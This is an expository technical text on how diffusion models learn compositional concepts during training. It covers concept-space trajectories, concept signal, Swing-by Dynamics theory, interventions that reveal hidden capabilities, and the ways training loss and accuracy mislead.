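A score on a finished model measures only the end of training. A model that draws small red circles when asked for small blue ones may keep making that mistake with more training, or it may be about to get them right. Park and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by measuring the outputs at many points during training and plotting them in concept space.

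### The procedure

1. Choose the concepts and prepare a probe or a rule-based measure for each one.
2. Train the generative model and save a checkpoint, meaning a copy of its weights, at regular intervals.
3. At every checkpoint, generate a batch of images for each condition, including the trained ones.
4. Read every concept in every image.
5. Average the readings for each condition. The averages are the coordinates of one point in concept space.
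6. Join each condition's points in the order of training. The result is its trajectory.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with other random seeds, and plot the separate runs as well as their average.
8. Look for the checkpoint at which the withheld condition's trajectory stops approaching a trained class and moves away from it.

This takes little compute for small images. Park and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so training with five seeds takes less than two hours.

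The numbers below are made up to show how to read a trajectory. They describe a model asked for small blue circles, with 160 images at each checkpoint. "Blue" and "small" are the average probabilities from the probe, so a small red circle belongs at (0, 1) and a small blue one at (1, 1).

| Step (illustrative) | Blue | Small | Distance to small red | Distance to small blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
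| 500 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model learns size first. By step 3,000 it draws small circles, but nearly all of them are red. Then the path turns and runs along the top of the plot towards blue.

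The path comes closest to small red at step 3,000, but the turn is better placed between steps 4,000 and 5,000. If each circle is clearly red or clearly blue, the standard error of a 10% average over 160 images is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 160), or about 0.024. The change from 0.08 to 0.10 is smaller than that, while the change from 0.10 to 0.35 is about ten times the standard error. More closely spaced checkpoints would narrow the range. This calculation ignores differences between runs, which add uncertainty.

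An average over seeds can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose five runs each switch from red to blue within 100 steps, but at different times between steps 4,500 and 6,500. The average then moves towards blue in stages and passes through values that no single run stays at for long. Plotting the runs separately avoids this problem, and Park and colleagues do so for four seeds.

### Concept signal

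Which concept the model learns first depends partly on how much each one changes the image. Park and colleagues call this the concept signal and define it, for the ith concept, as

σᵢ = |∂𝒢(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here 𝒢 is the data-generating process and z is the list of concept values. The signal is how much the image changes per unit change in the concept, with the other concepts held fixed.

The idea is that a concept with a strong signal has a large effect on the training loss. When an image is very noisy, the network can't see what colour the circle is and has to rely on the condition. If it ignores the colour in the condition, its error grows with the difference between the colours. In the strongest version that Park and colleagues describe, red averages (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue averages (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In the weak version, they average (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The squared difference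 per pixel is

strong: 0.8² + 0² + 0.8² = 1.28

weak: 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08

The loss is a squared error, so confusing the two colours costs roughly 16 times as much in the strong version.

As defined, the signal depends on the concept's units, so measuring size in millimetres instead of centimetres would divide it by ten. It also depends on the values of the other concepts. A colour change affects every pixel in the circle, so it changes four times as many pixels when the radius doubles. The colour signal is therefore weaker for small circles, which include the withheld class. Park and colleagues avoid most of these complications by comparing datasets that differ in colour contrast or in the size difference between large and small circles, without calculating the derivative.

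Learning speed is defined here as one divided by the number of training steps the model needs to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. The model learned faster when the two colours contrasted more, and also when the two sizes differed more.

Because this measure requires both concepts to be right, it doesn't show which one the model is getting wrong. For a later experiment with three concepts, Park and colleagues report each concept's accuracy separately. Changing one concept's signal most affected how fast the model learned that concept, but it also affected the other two.

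### Concept memorisation and the sudden turn

The relative strength of the signals also affects the route. A request for a small blue circle first produces small red circles when size has the stronger signal, and large blue ones when colour does. In both cases the model gets the stronger concept right and takes the other from a trained class. This is the concept memorisation described earlier, which Park and colleagues define more specifically as producing outputs that resemble the trained class sharing the concept with the strongest signal.

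The more unequal the signals are, the closer the path comes to that trained class and the longer the model takes to leave it. Someone who stopped training at this stage would conclude that the model had learned only to match an unfamiliar request to a familiar class.

Concept memorisation is easily confused with memorising training images, which usually happens much later. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment with two diffusion models, each trained on a different set of 2,048 CelebA images. Late in training, each model's outputs became less similar to the other's and more similar to its own training images. Stopping training early prevents this copying but can leave a model in the middle of concept memorisation.

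Park and colleagues find that, with enough training, many of their models' paths turn abruptly away from the trained class and towards small blue circles. They argue that a model already has the ability to vary the two concepts separately when its path turns, and they test this by intervening on the model.

When the colour signal is weak, the models also learn size before colour on circles they were trained to draw. The most informative checkpoints are therefore those where a model already draws large circles in blue but still draws small ones in red.

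### An equation that describes the turn

Park and colleagues wrote a simple equation of motion that reproduces the shape of these paths. Let c be the position on the colour axis and s the position on the size axis, with small blue at (1, 1). When size has the stronger signal, the equations are

dc/dt = (d(t) − c) / a

ds/dt = a · (1 − s)

d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

The target for size is 1 from the beginning. The target for colour, d(t), starts near 0 (red) and rises to 1 (blue) around t̂, the time at which the model learns colour. When a, which depends on the difference between the signals, is above 1, size changes quickly and colour slowly. The point therefore moves towards small red first, then turns towards small blue when the colour target changes.

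These equations use the targets that Park and colleagues give in their text. Their printed formula appears to have its two cases swapped. With those targets, it would move both coordinates towards 1 throughout, so the path would not turn.

The equations describe the turn but don't derive it. Their target starts at the wrong class and later moves to the right one, at a time supplied as an input. A good match to the measured paths shows that a shifting target is a convenient summary, but it doesn't explain why a network trained by ordinary gradient descent would behave as if it had one.

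### Swing-by Dynamics

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) try to derive a model's path through concept space from the training process. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, and four of its six authors also worked on the circle experiments.

A perfect image generator followed by a perfect probe would return the concept values the generator received, so a request for "small, blue" would return "small, blue". The structured identity mapping task therefore leaves out the images and trains a small network to copy its input.

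The training inputs form one cluster per concept, and there can be another cluster at the origin. The pth cluster lies on its own axis at distance μₚ from the origin, and its points vary by σₚ along that axis. In this work, μₚ plays the role of the concept signal, and σₚ represents the variety within a class rather than the signal. With two concepts, the origin corresponds to large red circles, the two clusters to large blue and small red ones, and the test point (μ₁, μ₂) to small blue ones.

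For a linear network with one layer, Yang and colleagues solve the training process exactly. If the initial weights are small, the kth coordinate of the output at the test point is approximately

μₖ · (1 − e^(−aₖt)), with aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

where s is the number of concepts and t is training time. Take distances of 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05 for both. Then

a₁ = 0.0025 + 1/2 ≈ 0.50

a₂ = 0.0025 + 4/2 ≈ 2.00

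The network learns the stronger concept about four times as fast. At t = 1, the strong coordinate is 86% of the way to its target and the weak one is 39% of the way. Each coordinate slows exponentially as it nears its target.

The formula also helps separate two possible causes of slower learning in the circle experiments. When Park and colleagues lower the colour contrast, they reduce the variation within each colour in the same proportion, so either change could slow learning. In the version where the red component averages 0.8 or 0.2 and varies by up to 0.1, its variance is 0.1²/3, or about 0.003. The term for the distance between the two averages is 0.6²/2 = 0.18. If the linear formula roughly holds here, almost all of the effect comes from the contrast.

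This one-layer network explains the order of learning, but each coordinate moves steadily towards its target and never turns back.

#### Why two layers can produce a detour

Yang and colleagues then analyse a linear network with two layers that share their weights, f(x) = UUᵀx. Write W for UUᵀ, and suppose that colour is the weak concept and size the strong one. At the test point, the outputs are

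colour = W_cc · μ_c + W_cs · μ_s

size = W_cs · μ_c + W_ss · μ_s

A correct network has W_cc = W_ss = 1 and W_cs = 0, because a nonzero cross weight W_cs would let size influence the colour output.

All the weights start close to zero and grow exponentially at first. With the same distances and spread as before, the growth rates are

W_ss: 2a_s ≈ 4.0

W_cs: a_c + a_s ≈ 2.5

W_cc: 2a_c ≈ 1.0

The cross weight therefore grows faster than the weight that should produce the colour. If the cross weight happens to start positive, the colour output rises and the network seems to be learning blue, although it is only adding some of the size input to the colour output.

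Then the large size weight starts to push the cross weight down. While W_cc is still tiny, the cross weight changes at the rate

W_cs · [(a_c + a_s) − ½ · W_ss · (3a_s + a_c)] ≈ W_cs · (2.5 − 3.3 · W_ss)

This becomes negative once W_ss passes about 0.77. The cross weight then shrinks, the colour output falls back towards red, and the test loss rises. Finally W_cc grows, the colour output rises again, this time because of W_cc rather than the cross weight, and the test loss falls. Yang and colleagues call this fall, rise and second fall in test loss Swing-by Dynamics. The training loss falls throughout.

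#### What the theory proves

The formal results for the two-layer network are narrower than this account. Under certain assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that the weights on the diagonal, such as W_ss and W_cc, grow in order of signal strength and settle near 1, while the cross weights stay small. They say these assumptions commonly hold in practice. Together, however, the assumptions require initial entries of W below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than in ordinary networks. The assumptions also keep the cross weights below 0.01 at all times, so any detour in the proved case would be too small to see. The evidence for visible detours comes from the growth argument and simulations.

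In the simulations, four-layer linear networks first approached the test point, then turned towards the cluster with the stronger signal, and later reached the test point. The detour was strong with two input dimensions, but with 64, progress only slowed for a while. Yang and colleagues found that removing every training point near the test point made little difference, so stray examples there don't explain the detour.

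With three or four concepts, the test loss can fall three or four separate times. But Yang and colleagues had to choose the signal strengths carefully and tune the random seed to get these curves. In another three-concept run, the network never learned the weakest concept and stayed at a point that combined only the other two.

Linearity limits what the network can explain in a more basic way. Its output for small blue is always the sum of its outputs for large blue and small red, because (μ₁, μ₂) = (μ₁, 0) + (0, μ₂). If it gets both trained classes exactly right, it must get the withheld one right too. The models in VGL and MOSAIC learned their trained combinations and still failed on many new ones, which can't happen in a linear network. The theory can explain why a model takes a detour before succeeding, but not why it would fail permanently after fitting its training data.

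*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) goes somewhat further. It predicts when a network will learn a rule that the training facts determine, and it treats rules that those facts do not determine as a separate cause of failure. This distinction matters for the missing corner, where "small circles are red" fits the training images as well as the intended rule does. But these results also cover only shallow and deep linear networks in simple worlds where relations add together.

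#### The check on a diffusion model

Yang and colleagues used the coloured circles again to test whether a diffusion model behaves the same way. Large circles had a diameter of 70% of the image and small ones 30%. The team varied the contrast between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7, trained five models for 20,000 steps each, and measured the images with a probe, as Park and colleagues had done.

The path first bent towards the concept with the stronger signal and later turned towards small blue. Changing the contrast could reverse which concept came first. The squared distance to the correct point in concept space fell, rose and fell again. Movement along the path slowed roughly exponentially.

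This agrees with the theory, but it is weaker support than it might seem. Park and colleagues had already observed the bend in almost the same experiment. A path that starts towards the correct corner and then turns towards a neighbouring one must also show a rise in error, as the distances in the illustrative table do, so the rise and the bend are largely the same observation. A stronger test would be to look for the mechanism, for example by checking whether the size input influences the drawn colour early in training and stops doing so just before the path turns back.

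### Three concepts and photographs

Park and colleagues also plotted trajectories for their three-concept design, which adds background colour to object colour and size. When object colour had the strongest signal, the models eventually reached the withheld classes. One withheld class first followed the path of a trained class that differed from it in a single concept, then curved away.

When size had the strongest signal, two of the three withheld classes were still wrong after 80,000 steps, four times the usual length of training. Their paths still contained sharp turns, which Park and colleagues take as signs that the models had acquired the ability to vary the background colour. Whether or not that is right, a turn does not guarantee that ordinary requests will succeed later.

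For a more realistic test, they trained the same kind of model on CelebA portraits, with gender and smiling as the concepts. They withheld smiling women from the training set, which contained smiling men, non-smiling men and non-smiling women. They resized the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 2 million steps, which took about 24 hours.

The paper's main text and appendix describe the result differently. According to the main text, the path turns suddenly after a phase of concept memorisation, and the model learns to generalise beyond its training data. In the appendix, Park and colleagues report that the model did not fully generalise within 2 million steps. When asked for smiling women, it first followed the path for non-smiling women. The path then changed direction, but the outputs remained strongly biased towards the trained classes, and as the model improved on one concept,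 it got worse on the other.

The appendix is more detailed and probably the better guide. It states that the purpose was to see whether the same patterns appear in real data, not to achieve good generalisation. If the appendix is right, the run is evidence that concept memorisation and a change of direction occur with photographs, but not that the model eventually succeeds. A second CelebA run, which withheld women in hats, ended near women without hats after the same number of steps.

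The path in the first run fits Park and colleagues' guess that gender has a stronger signal than smiling. It can't confirm the guess, though, because they have no separate measurement of either signal.

### Choosing the axes and dating the turn

A trajectory shows only the concepts the experimenter chose to measure. If a model draws small blue squares, they appear at the same point as small blue circles on a plot of colour and size. The procedure also needs labels to train or check the probes, and these are easy to get for images made by a drawing program but much harder to get for photographs.

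In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require choosing axes in advance. They trained small transformers, with 2.65 million parameters, on inputs containing pairs of x and y linked by a hidden linear rule. The model has to predict the next y. The training rules come from a fixed list, so a model can either specialise in those rules or use ridge regression, a general method that works for rules the model has never seen.

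Carroll and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences, or 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the predictions vary most, to the checkpoints of all their models together. The second direction largely separated the general method from the specialised one. Models trained on a task list of intermediate length first moved towards the general method, then turned away from it to specialise. The circle models go the other way, from a trained class to the new combination.

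This avoids labels, but someone still has to work out what the directions mean. Carroll and colleagues could interpret them because they knew both ideal solutions and could plot them in the same space. Nobody has a formula for the ideal generator of smiling portraits, so it can't be plotted the same way. The first two directions also accounted for only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions, so a model could change a lot without moving much on the plot.

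They date the turn to the step at which the loss on rules outside the training list is lowest, a method that would be easy to adopt for images. Park and colleagues give no numerical definition of a turn, so readers have to judge it from the curve. In an earlier workshop paper, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, Park, Okawa and colleagues say that the path can be used to pinpoint when a model acquires the ability. To support that claim, they would need to date the turn by a fixed rule before looking at any other evidence about the ability. One such rule would place the turn at the last checkpoint before the distance to the nearest trained class grows by more than, say, three standard errors. In the illustrative table, this gives step 4,000.

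### Larger models and other kinds of data

Most of these findings come from small models and, as Jeong and colleagues point out, from scenes with a single object. Researchers have applied related ideas more widely, but usually with a path that measures something else.

The closest match outside ordinary images comes from physics. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct 16 by 16 grids of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. Two properties summarise such a grid. The magnetisation is the sum of the spins, and the energy depends on how many neighbours point the same way. Both can be calculated with fixed formulas, so no probe is needed. The networks learned magnetisation before energy, although deep networks trained at moderate or high learning rates got stuck before learning either. As in the circle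 experiments, the networks learned one known property before another, but Weinmann and Klopotek did not withhold combinations of the two.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) plotted the training of several language models as paths by applying principal component analysis to their losses on individual pieces of text. The paths pivoted in the same period that the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Only the one-layer model, which didn't improve in this way, had no pivot. The paper dated the period from a separate measure of that ability, so the match is more convincing than a turn identified by eye.

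*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines saved checkpoints of a much larger model, OLMo-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. It tracks how the model internally represents questions about people mentioned in a prompt. Early in training, after 5 billion tokens (pieces of text), the representation depended on which person the question named. Later it depended on the order in which the prompt mentioned the people, and this change came before the model could use the new arrangement to answer. That resembles the gap Park and colleagues propose between acquiring an ability and showing it. But the paper measures internal representations, so it doesn't show the model's outputs following a path like the one for small blue circles.

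*Stories in Space* (2026) places language models' behaviour in a space of concepts and finds that it follows smooth paths as a trained model reads a text, with the model's weights fixed. This is evidence that a few conceptual axes can describe a language model's behaviour, but it doesn't show the order in which training produced that behaviour.

For models trained by other people, the first obstacle is often getting the checkpoints. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that open-source releases usually don't include checkpoints from the middle of training. In the paper's own training run, features that responded to both images and matching text were present after 1% of training. Some later came to represent completely different concepts, so a label given to a feature at the end of training may be wrong for it at an earlier checkpoint.

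## Checking for abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Partway through training, Park and colleagues' model draws small red circles when asked for small blue ones. That doesn't prove it can't draw small blue circles. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Competence is commonly defined as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024).

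Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks only their first language. Anyone who never gives that person a reason to use their second language will underestimate what they can do. Similarly, several language models did badly on a set of difficult tasks, then much better once researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

Failure can also reflect a real lack of ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* uses the distinction between performance and competence to separate such failures from superficial ones. For the circle model, this means finding which part of the model causes the failure. A small network, the embedding module, turns the requested colour and size into a longer list of numbers called an embedding. The main network uses the embedding while it removes noise from the image. The main network may be unable to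 draw small blue circles, or it may be able to draw them but receive an embedding that leads it to draw red ones.

Naive prompting, which uses the ordinary conditioning from training, can't distinguish these cases, so Park and colleagues intervene on the model. If an intervention gets the model to produce small blue circles while naive prompting still fails, they call the ability a hidden capability.

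### Adding blue and subtracting large

The first intervention changes the embedding.

1. Enter a condition with a very strong blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and record its embedding, u.
2. Take the embedding h of the ordinary request and find the part of it that points along u. This part is h_blue = (h · u / u · u) u.
3. Find h_large in the same way, starting from a condition with the size set to 0.7.
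4. Generate images from the altered embedding:

h′ = h + α · h_blue − β · h_large

Park and colleagues tried four values of α (0.1, 1, 2 and 4) and four of β (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), which makes 16 pairs. Since h_blue is already part of h, setting α to 1 doubles that component and setting α to 4 makes it five times as large. Setting β to 1 subtracts all of h_large.

Each of these directions may not isolate a single attribute. The vector u is the embedding of a complete condition, so it also reflects the size specified along with blue. Strengthening it could change more than the colour.

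### Entering a more extreme colour

The second intervention, overprompting, leaves the embedding alone and changes the numbers that the user enters. In this experiment the average red is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and the average blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so the two colours are fairly similar. Park and colleagues entered five blues of the form

(0.4 − k, 0.4 − k, 0.6 + k), with k = 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35

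They describe this as continuing along the line from the average red to the average blue. That line would keep the green component at 0.4, but the colours they list also reduce it. Anyone repeating the experiment should probably use the listed colours.

For each checkpoint, they report the highest joint accuracy (the share of images with both colour and size correct) among the five colours. The first colour, with k = 0, is the ordinary average blue, so apart from sampling noise, overprompting can't score worse than an ordinary request for that blue.

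### Results over five runs

| Method | Accuracy on small blue circles |
|---|---|
| Naive prompting | close to 100% from about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Changing the embedding | high in all five runs from about 6,000 steps |
| Overprompting | high in all five runs from about 6,000 steps |

Even in the runs where naive prompting never works, both interventions produce the right images. Someone who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that they hadn't learned to combine small with blue.

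The two interventions also start working at about the same time, and that time is similar in every run. Park and colleagues marked the point on each model's path through concept space where intervention accuracy reaches 50%. These points fall near the path's sudden turn away from small red circles, for four random seeds and several levels of colour contrast.

They conclude that training has two phases. The model first learns to change colour and size separately, and later learns to connect ordinary requests to that ability. They hypothesise that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, but most of their evidence comes from synthetic images.

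### Transplanting the embedding module

If the second phase mainly improves the embedding module, a partly trained model should do better when given a fully trained module. Park and colleagues tested this by putting the embedding module from the last checkpoint into earlier checkpoints of the same run. They then used the ordinary prompt to ask for small blue circles.

The transplant worked from about the same step as the other interventions for only some of the five seeds. The main text links success to runs whose final checkpoint responds correctly to naive prompting. This makes sense because a module that doesn't work in its own final model is unlikely to work in an earlier one.

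Unlike the other interventions, the transplant test needs no extreme input and no search for the best strength. But the transplanted module has had thousands more training steps than the rest of the model. If the module keeps colour and size separate, then part of the ability to combine them came from the later checkpoint. A successful transplant therefore shows that the main network had developed its part of the ability early, but not that the whole model had the ability by then.

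### Masked prompts and portraits

Park and colleagues also tried overprompting in the blue-triangle experiment. With the word "red" masked in half of the red-triangle prompts, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

They also intervened on the internal representations of the CelebA model that never learned to draw women in hats on request. With the intervention, accuracy on women in hats rose about 500,000 steps into the 2-million-step training run.

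This is evidence that the gap between interventions and prompts isn't limited to drawings of circles. It doesn't show the second phase, because naive prompting never caught up with the intervention. The combination that needed the intervention is probably easy to find in ordinary photographs, so a failed prompt can be misleading even for a fairly mundane request.

### Amplifying the condition with guidance

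Classifier-free guidance also strengthens a request, but it acts on the model's noise estimates. Its weighted combination of the estimates for a condition h and a blank condition ∅ can be written as

ε̂ = f(xₜ | ∅) + w · [f(xₜ | h) − f(xₜ | ∅)]

The term in square brackets is how much the condition changes the estimate. With w = 1, the result is the ordinary conditional estimate. If the blank estimate for a pixel is 0.2 and the conditional estimate is 0.5, then w = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

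Guidance can only amplify a difference that already exists. If a model makes identical estimates for "small blue" and "small red", the formula gives identical results for both requests, however large w is, so guidance can't make the circle blue.

Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that guidance improved the results for small blue circles only after the turn, and that the turn remained visible at every guidance strength they tried. They argue that stronger guidance should have made the turn disappear if the model had acquired the ability gradually.

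Sethi and colleagues tested guidance on a different problem, drawing circles larger or smaller than any in training. They trained one model with the condition blanked 10% of the time and varied the guidance weight w from 1 to 100. Values up to 4 improved accuracy between the trained radii and outside their range, but raised the upper limit only from radius 22 to 24. At w = 10 and above, accuracy outside the range stayed below 10%.

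Even the gain of two radii is less impressive than it looks, because the three models trained without any blanking already succeeded at radius 24 with no guidance. Those models averaged 51.5% outside the range, and the model trained for guidance did worse at every value of w. Blanking some of the conditions may have weakened extrapolation, and moderate guidance may have recovered part of the loss, but one run can't establish that.

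The two sets of results are compatible. Park and colleagues tested an unseen combination at many points in training, while Sethi and colleagues tested unseen values in a finished model. In both cases, guidance helped somewhat where the model already responded to the condition, but it did not make up for a missing response.

Guidance against a blank condition strengthens size and colour together. Subtracting the estimate for "small red" from the one for "small blue" would strengthen only the effect of colour. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of difference to isolate one concept in a prompt, for example by comparing "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with "pencil drawing". Computing such a difference for the circle model at each checkpoint would show when colour starts to affect small circles.

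### Could the intervention supply the answer?

A strong enough intervention could make almost any model succeed. At the extreme, the intervention could be training the model on small blue circles. The definition of a capability sets no limit on how much help is allowed, so the result means little unless the intervention is modest.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, give more help than Park and colleagues do. Their images show one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". To steer a trained model, they collect images of the target combination and search for a vector v that minimises the usual denoising loss on them:

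L(v) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, y, v)‖²

Here y is the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, and only v changes. The sampler then adds v either to the text encoding or to the middle layer of the network.

In one experiment, squares appeared behind other shapes in training but never in front. Prompting for a square in front failed, but adding a steering vector to the text encoding worked more than half the time. In another experiment, all circles at the back were blue in training, and no other shapes there were. Prompting couldn't separate blue from circles, but steering could to a moderate extent.

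These averages over four models support the view that a model may be able to draw more than prompts reveal. However, the search for v used images of exactly the combinations missing from training. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that needing such images is a practical limitation, but it also complicates the interpretation, because the vector may have added information that the model lacked.

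Steering doesn't always work, which is evidence against the idea that a steering vector can supply everything. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained models on captions that specified fewer than two of the four concepts (the colour and shape of each object), average accuracy fell below 30% even with steering. The models usually got the captioned concepts right and did little better than chance on the others. For some withheld combinations, every method scored close to zero.

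Park and colleagues use more modest interventions. The researchers build the blue direction from colour values, without using images of small blue circles. However, they use the withheld class to pick the most accurate of five colours, and trying 16 pairs of α and β could also let them choose the best pair using that class.

Choosing the best setting inflates the score, but probably not by enough to explain a change from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Suppose every setting has a true success rate of 10% and each score comes from 32 images. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 32), or about 5 percentage points. The best of five settings would then score about 16% on average, and the best of 16 about 19%.

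A different problem with extreme inputs is that they change what the model is asked to draw. The most extreme colour, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), is a vivid blue, while the withheld class has an average colour of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The probe only classifies colours as red or blue, so it could count a vivid blue circle as correct despite its wrong shade. Measuring the pixel colours would show whether the model draws the withheld blue.

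Park and colleagues have a good reply to most of these objections, because the same interventions fail before the turn. If adding blue to the embedding were enough by itself to produce small blue circles, it should work at step 3,000 as well as at step 6,000. Choosing the best of several settings should also help equally at both. Something in the model must therefore have changed between those steps.

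### A sudden ability or a response that grows?

The model may have acquired a new ability at around 6,000 steps, or its response to colour may have grown gradually and become strong enough by then for an extreme input to work.

A simple calculation shows why the second explanation is hard to rule out. Put colour on a scale from 0 for the average red to 1 for the average blue, and suppose that the colour of a small circle is

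output = g · input

where g starts near 0 and rises smoothly towards 1 during training. Suppose also that the probe calls an output blue once it passes 0.5. Using only the blue component to place the five overprompting colours on this scale gives the following.

| Blue component entered | Input on the scale | Value of g needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (ordinary) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
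| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 0.18 |

Prompting with the most extreme colour works long before prompting with the ordinary one, even though the model learns gradually. In any run where g stops at 0.4, overprompting works but naive prompting never does.

The masked triangles fit this explanation well. When half the prompts are masked, Park and colleagues' formula gives a requested blue triangle a colour halfway between red and blue. A model that responds to colour at half strength should draw blue when the input is stronger.

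A weak response still counts as a hidden capability under the definition, since the model can produce the right image. The disagreement is over whether the model acquires the capability suddenly. Two different interventions start working at about the same training step, which is some evidence of a sudden change. But both push the model strongly toward blue, so a response that grows gradually could produce the same pattern.

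Park and colleagues could test this by reporting each strength separately. If the response grows gradually, stronger colours should start working earlier, in the order shown in the table. If the model acquires the ability suddenly, several strengths should start working at the same time. Readers can't distinguish these patterns when only the best of the five results is reported.

### Controls that would strengthen the case

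Several other controls would be cheap to run on the circle models.

| Control | Result that would support a hidden capability |
|---|---|
| Add random directions of the same length as α · h_blue | They rarely produce small blue circles |
| Choose α, β and the overprompting colour on one run, then use them unchanged on new runs | The new runs still succeed from about 6,000 steps |
| Apply the blue direction to large red circles | The colour changes and the size doesn't |
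| Train a model with randomly shuffled colour labels | The same interventions fail |
| Search for a steering vector at checkpoints before the turn | The search fails there and succeeds soon after |

Random directions matter because a model close to switching from red to blue might switch after almost any disturbance. Fixing the settings in advance prevents anyone from picking the best one after seeing the results.

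The steering vector is the hardest test. Park and colleagues suggest that no method of prompting can produce the right images before the turn, but they tried only a few. Their blue direction also depends on the embedding module, which early in training may not represent blue well enough to give a useful direction. The main network could then have the ability without either intervention revealing it. If a steering vector produced small blue circles at step 3,000, the turn would mark when these interventions start to work, and the network could have gained the ability earlier.

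## What loss, accuracy and distribution scores show and miss

Most researchers track simpler measures than a model's path through concept space. Training loss requires no extra computation, and joint accuracy gives a single figure for each request. Park and colleagues argue that these measures aren't enough, because neither the loss nor the accuracy curve clearly shows when their model learns to vary colour and size separately.

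### Loss can stay level while a model learns to count

Sethi and colleagues followed one model as it learned to draw between two and seven circles. Its training set included all of these counts.

| Training steps | Accuracy on trained counts | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 14% | about 0.017 |
| 120,000 | 95% | about 0.017 |
| about 200,000 | 100% | about 0.017 |

Someone who watched only the loss could have stopped training at step 30,000, when most images still had the wrong number of circles. Sethi and colleagues therefore used accuracy to decide how long to train on counts.

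The loss barely moves, partly because each circle covers only about 61 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 1.5%, and the loss averages the squared error over every pixel.

Noise shrinks the effect further. The network estimates the noise, but each estimate also implies a clean image. If a pixel of that clean image is wrong by δ, the squared error in the noise estimate is

δ² · ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Suppose that pixel values run from −1 to 1, that a circle differs from the background by 1, and that ᾱₜ is 0.01, so the noise almost hides the circles. Leaving out one circle then adds

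0.015 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.00015

to the loss at that step, which is less than 1% of 0.017. With less noise the multiplier is larger, but the circles are visible in the noisy image, so the network hardly needs the requested count. The count matters most at the noise levels where getting it wrong costs least.

The loss also doesn't measure how mistakes in the model's own layouts build up during generation. The model is trained only on noisy versions of real images, which already contain the right number of circles. When it generates an image, it starts from pure noise, and an early mistake in the layout can persist to the end.

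### Accuracy can fall while the loss improves

Jeong and colleagues found a worse mismatch when they trained models to draw one to ten spheres. Again, every count was in the training data. With 10,000 training images, counting accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Their U-Net counted most accurately at step 2,000. By step 20,000 it often drew too few spheres, although the images were still sharp and varied.

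Accuracy was worst for higher counts. Even at its best checkpoint, the U-Net drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. Smaller and larger networks had the same problem. Jeong and colleagues also trained the part of the network that encodes the requested count to keep different counts distinct, but accuracy still collapsed.

They call this selective overfitting, meaning the model keeps improving on details of the training images unrelated to the count. The calculation above makes this plausible, since small improvements across thousands of pixels can easily outweigh one missing sphere.

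Jeong and colleagues saw a similar result when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large pretrained model, on 1,500 image–text pairs from SPEC, a benchmark with realistic scenes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training loss fell on both the counting pairs and the spatial-relation pairs. Accuracy rose on spatial relations but fell on counting, and this held across several LoRA settings.

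The test prompts were the same ones used for fine-tuning, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the decline. An object detector did the counting, and its errors add some uncertainty. Still, the loss fell in both cases while accuracy rose in one and fell in the other, so a falling loss didn't show whether the model was getting better at the task.

### Correct counts from copied images

Accuracy can also mislead, because a model that copies a training image of seven spheres is marked correct when the prompt asks for seven spheres. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on only 2,000 images, the models counted almost perfectly because they were reproducing their training images.

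To detect copying, Jeong and colleagues compare each output x with its nearest training image, a₁, and its second nearest, a₂. They count the output as memorised if

‖x − a₁‖ / ‖x − a₂‖ < 1/3

where the distances are between pixel values. If the nearest image is at distance 2 and the next at distance 10, the ratio is 0.2 and the output counts as a copy. If the distances are 8 and 10, it doesn't. The memorisation rate is the share of outputs that count as copies.

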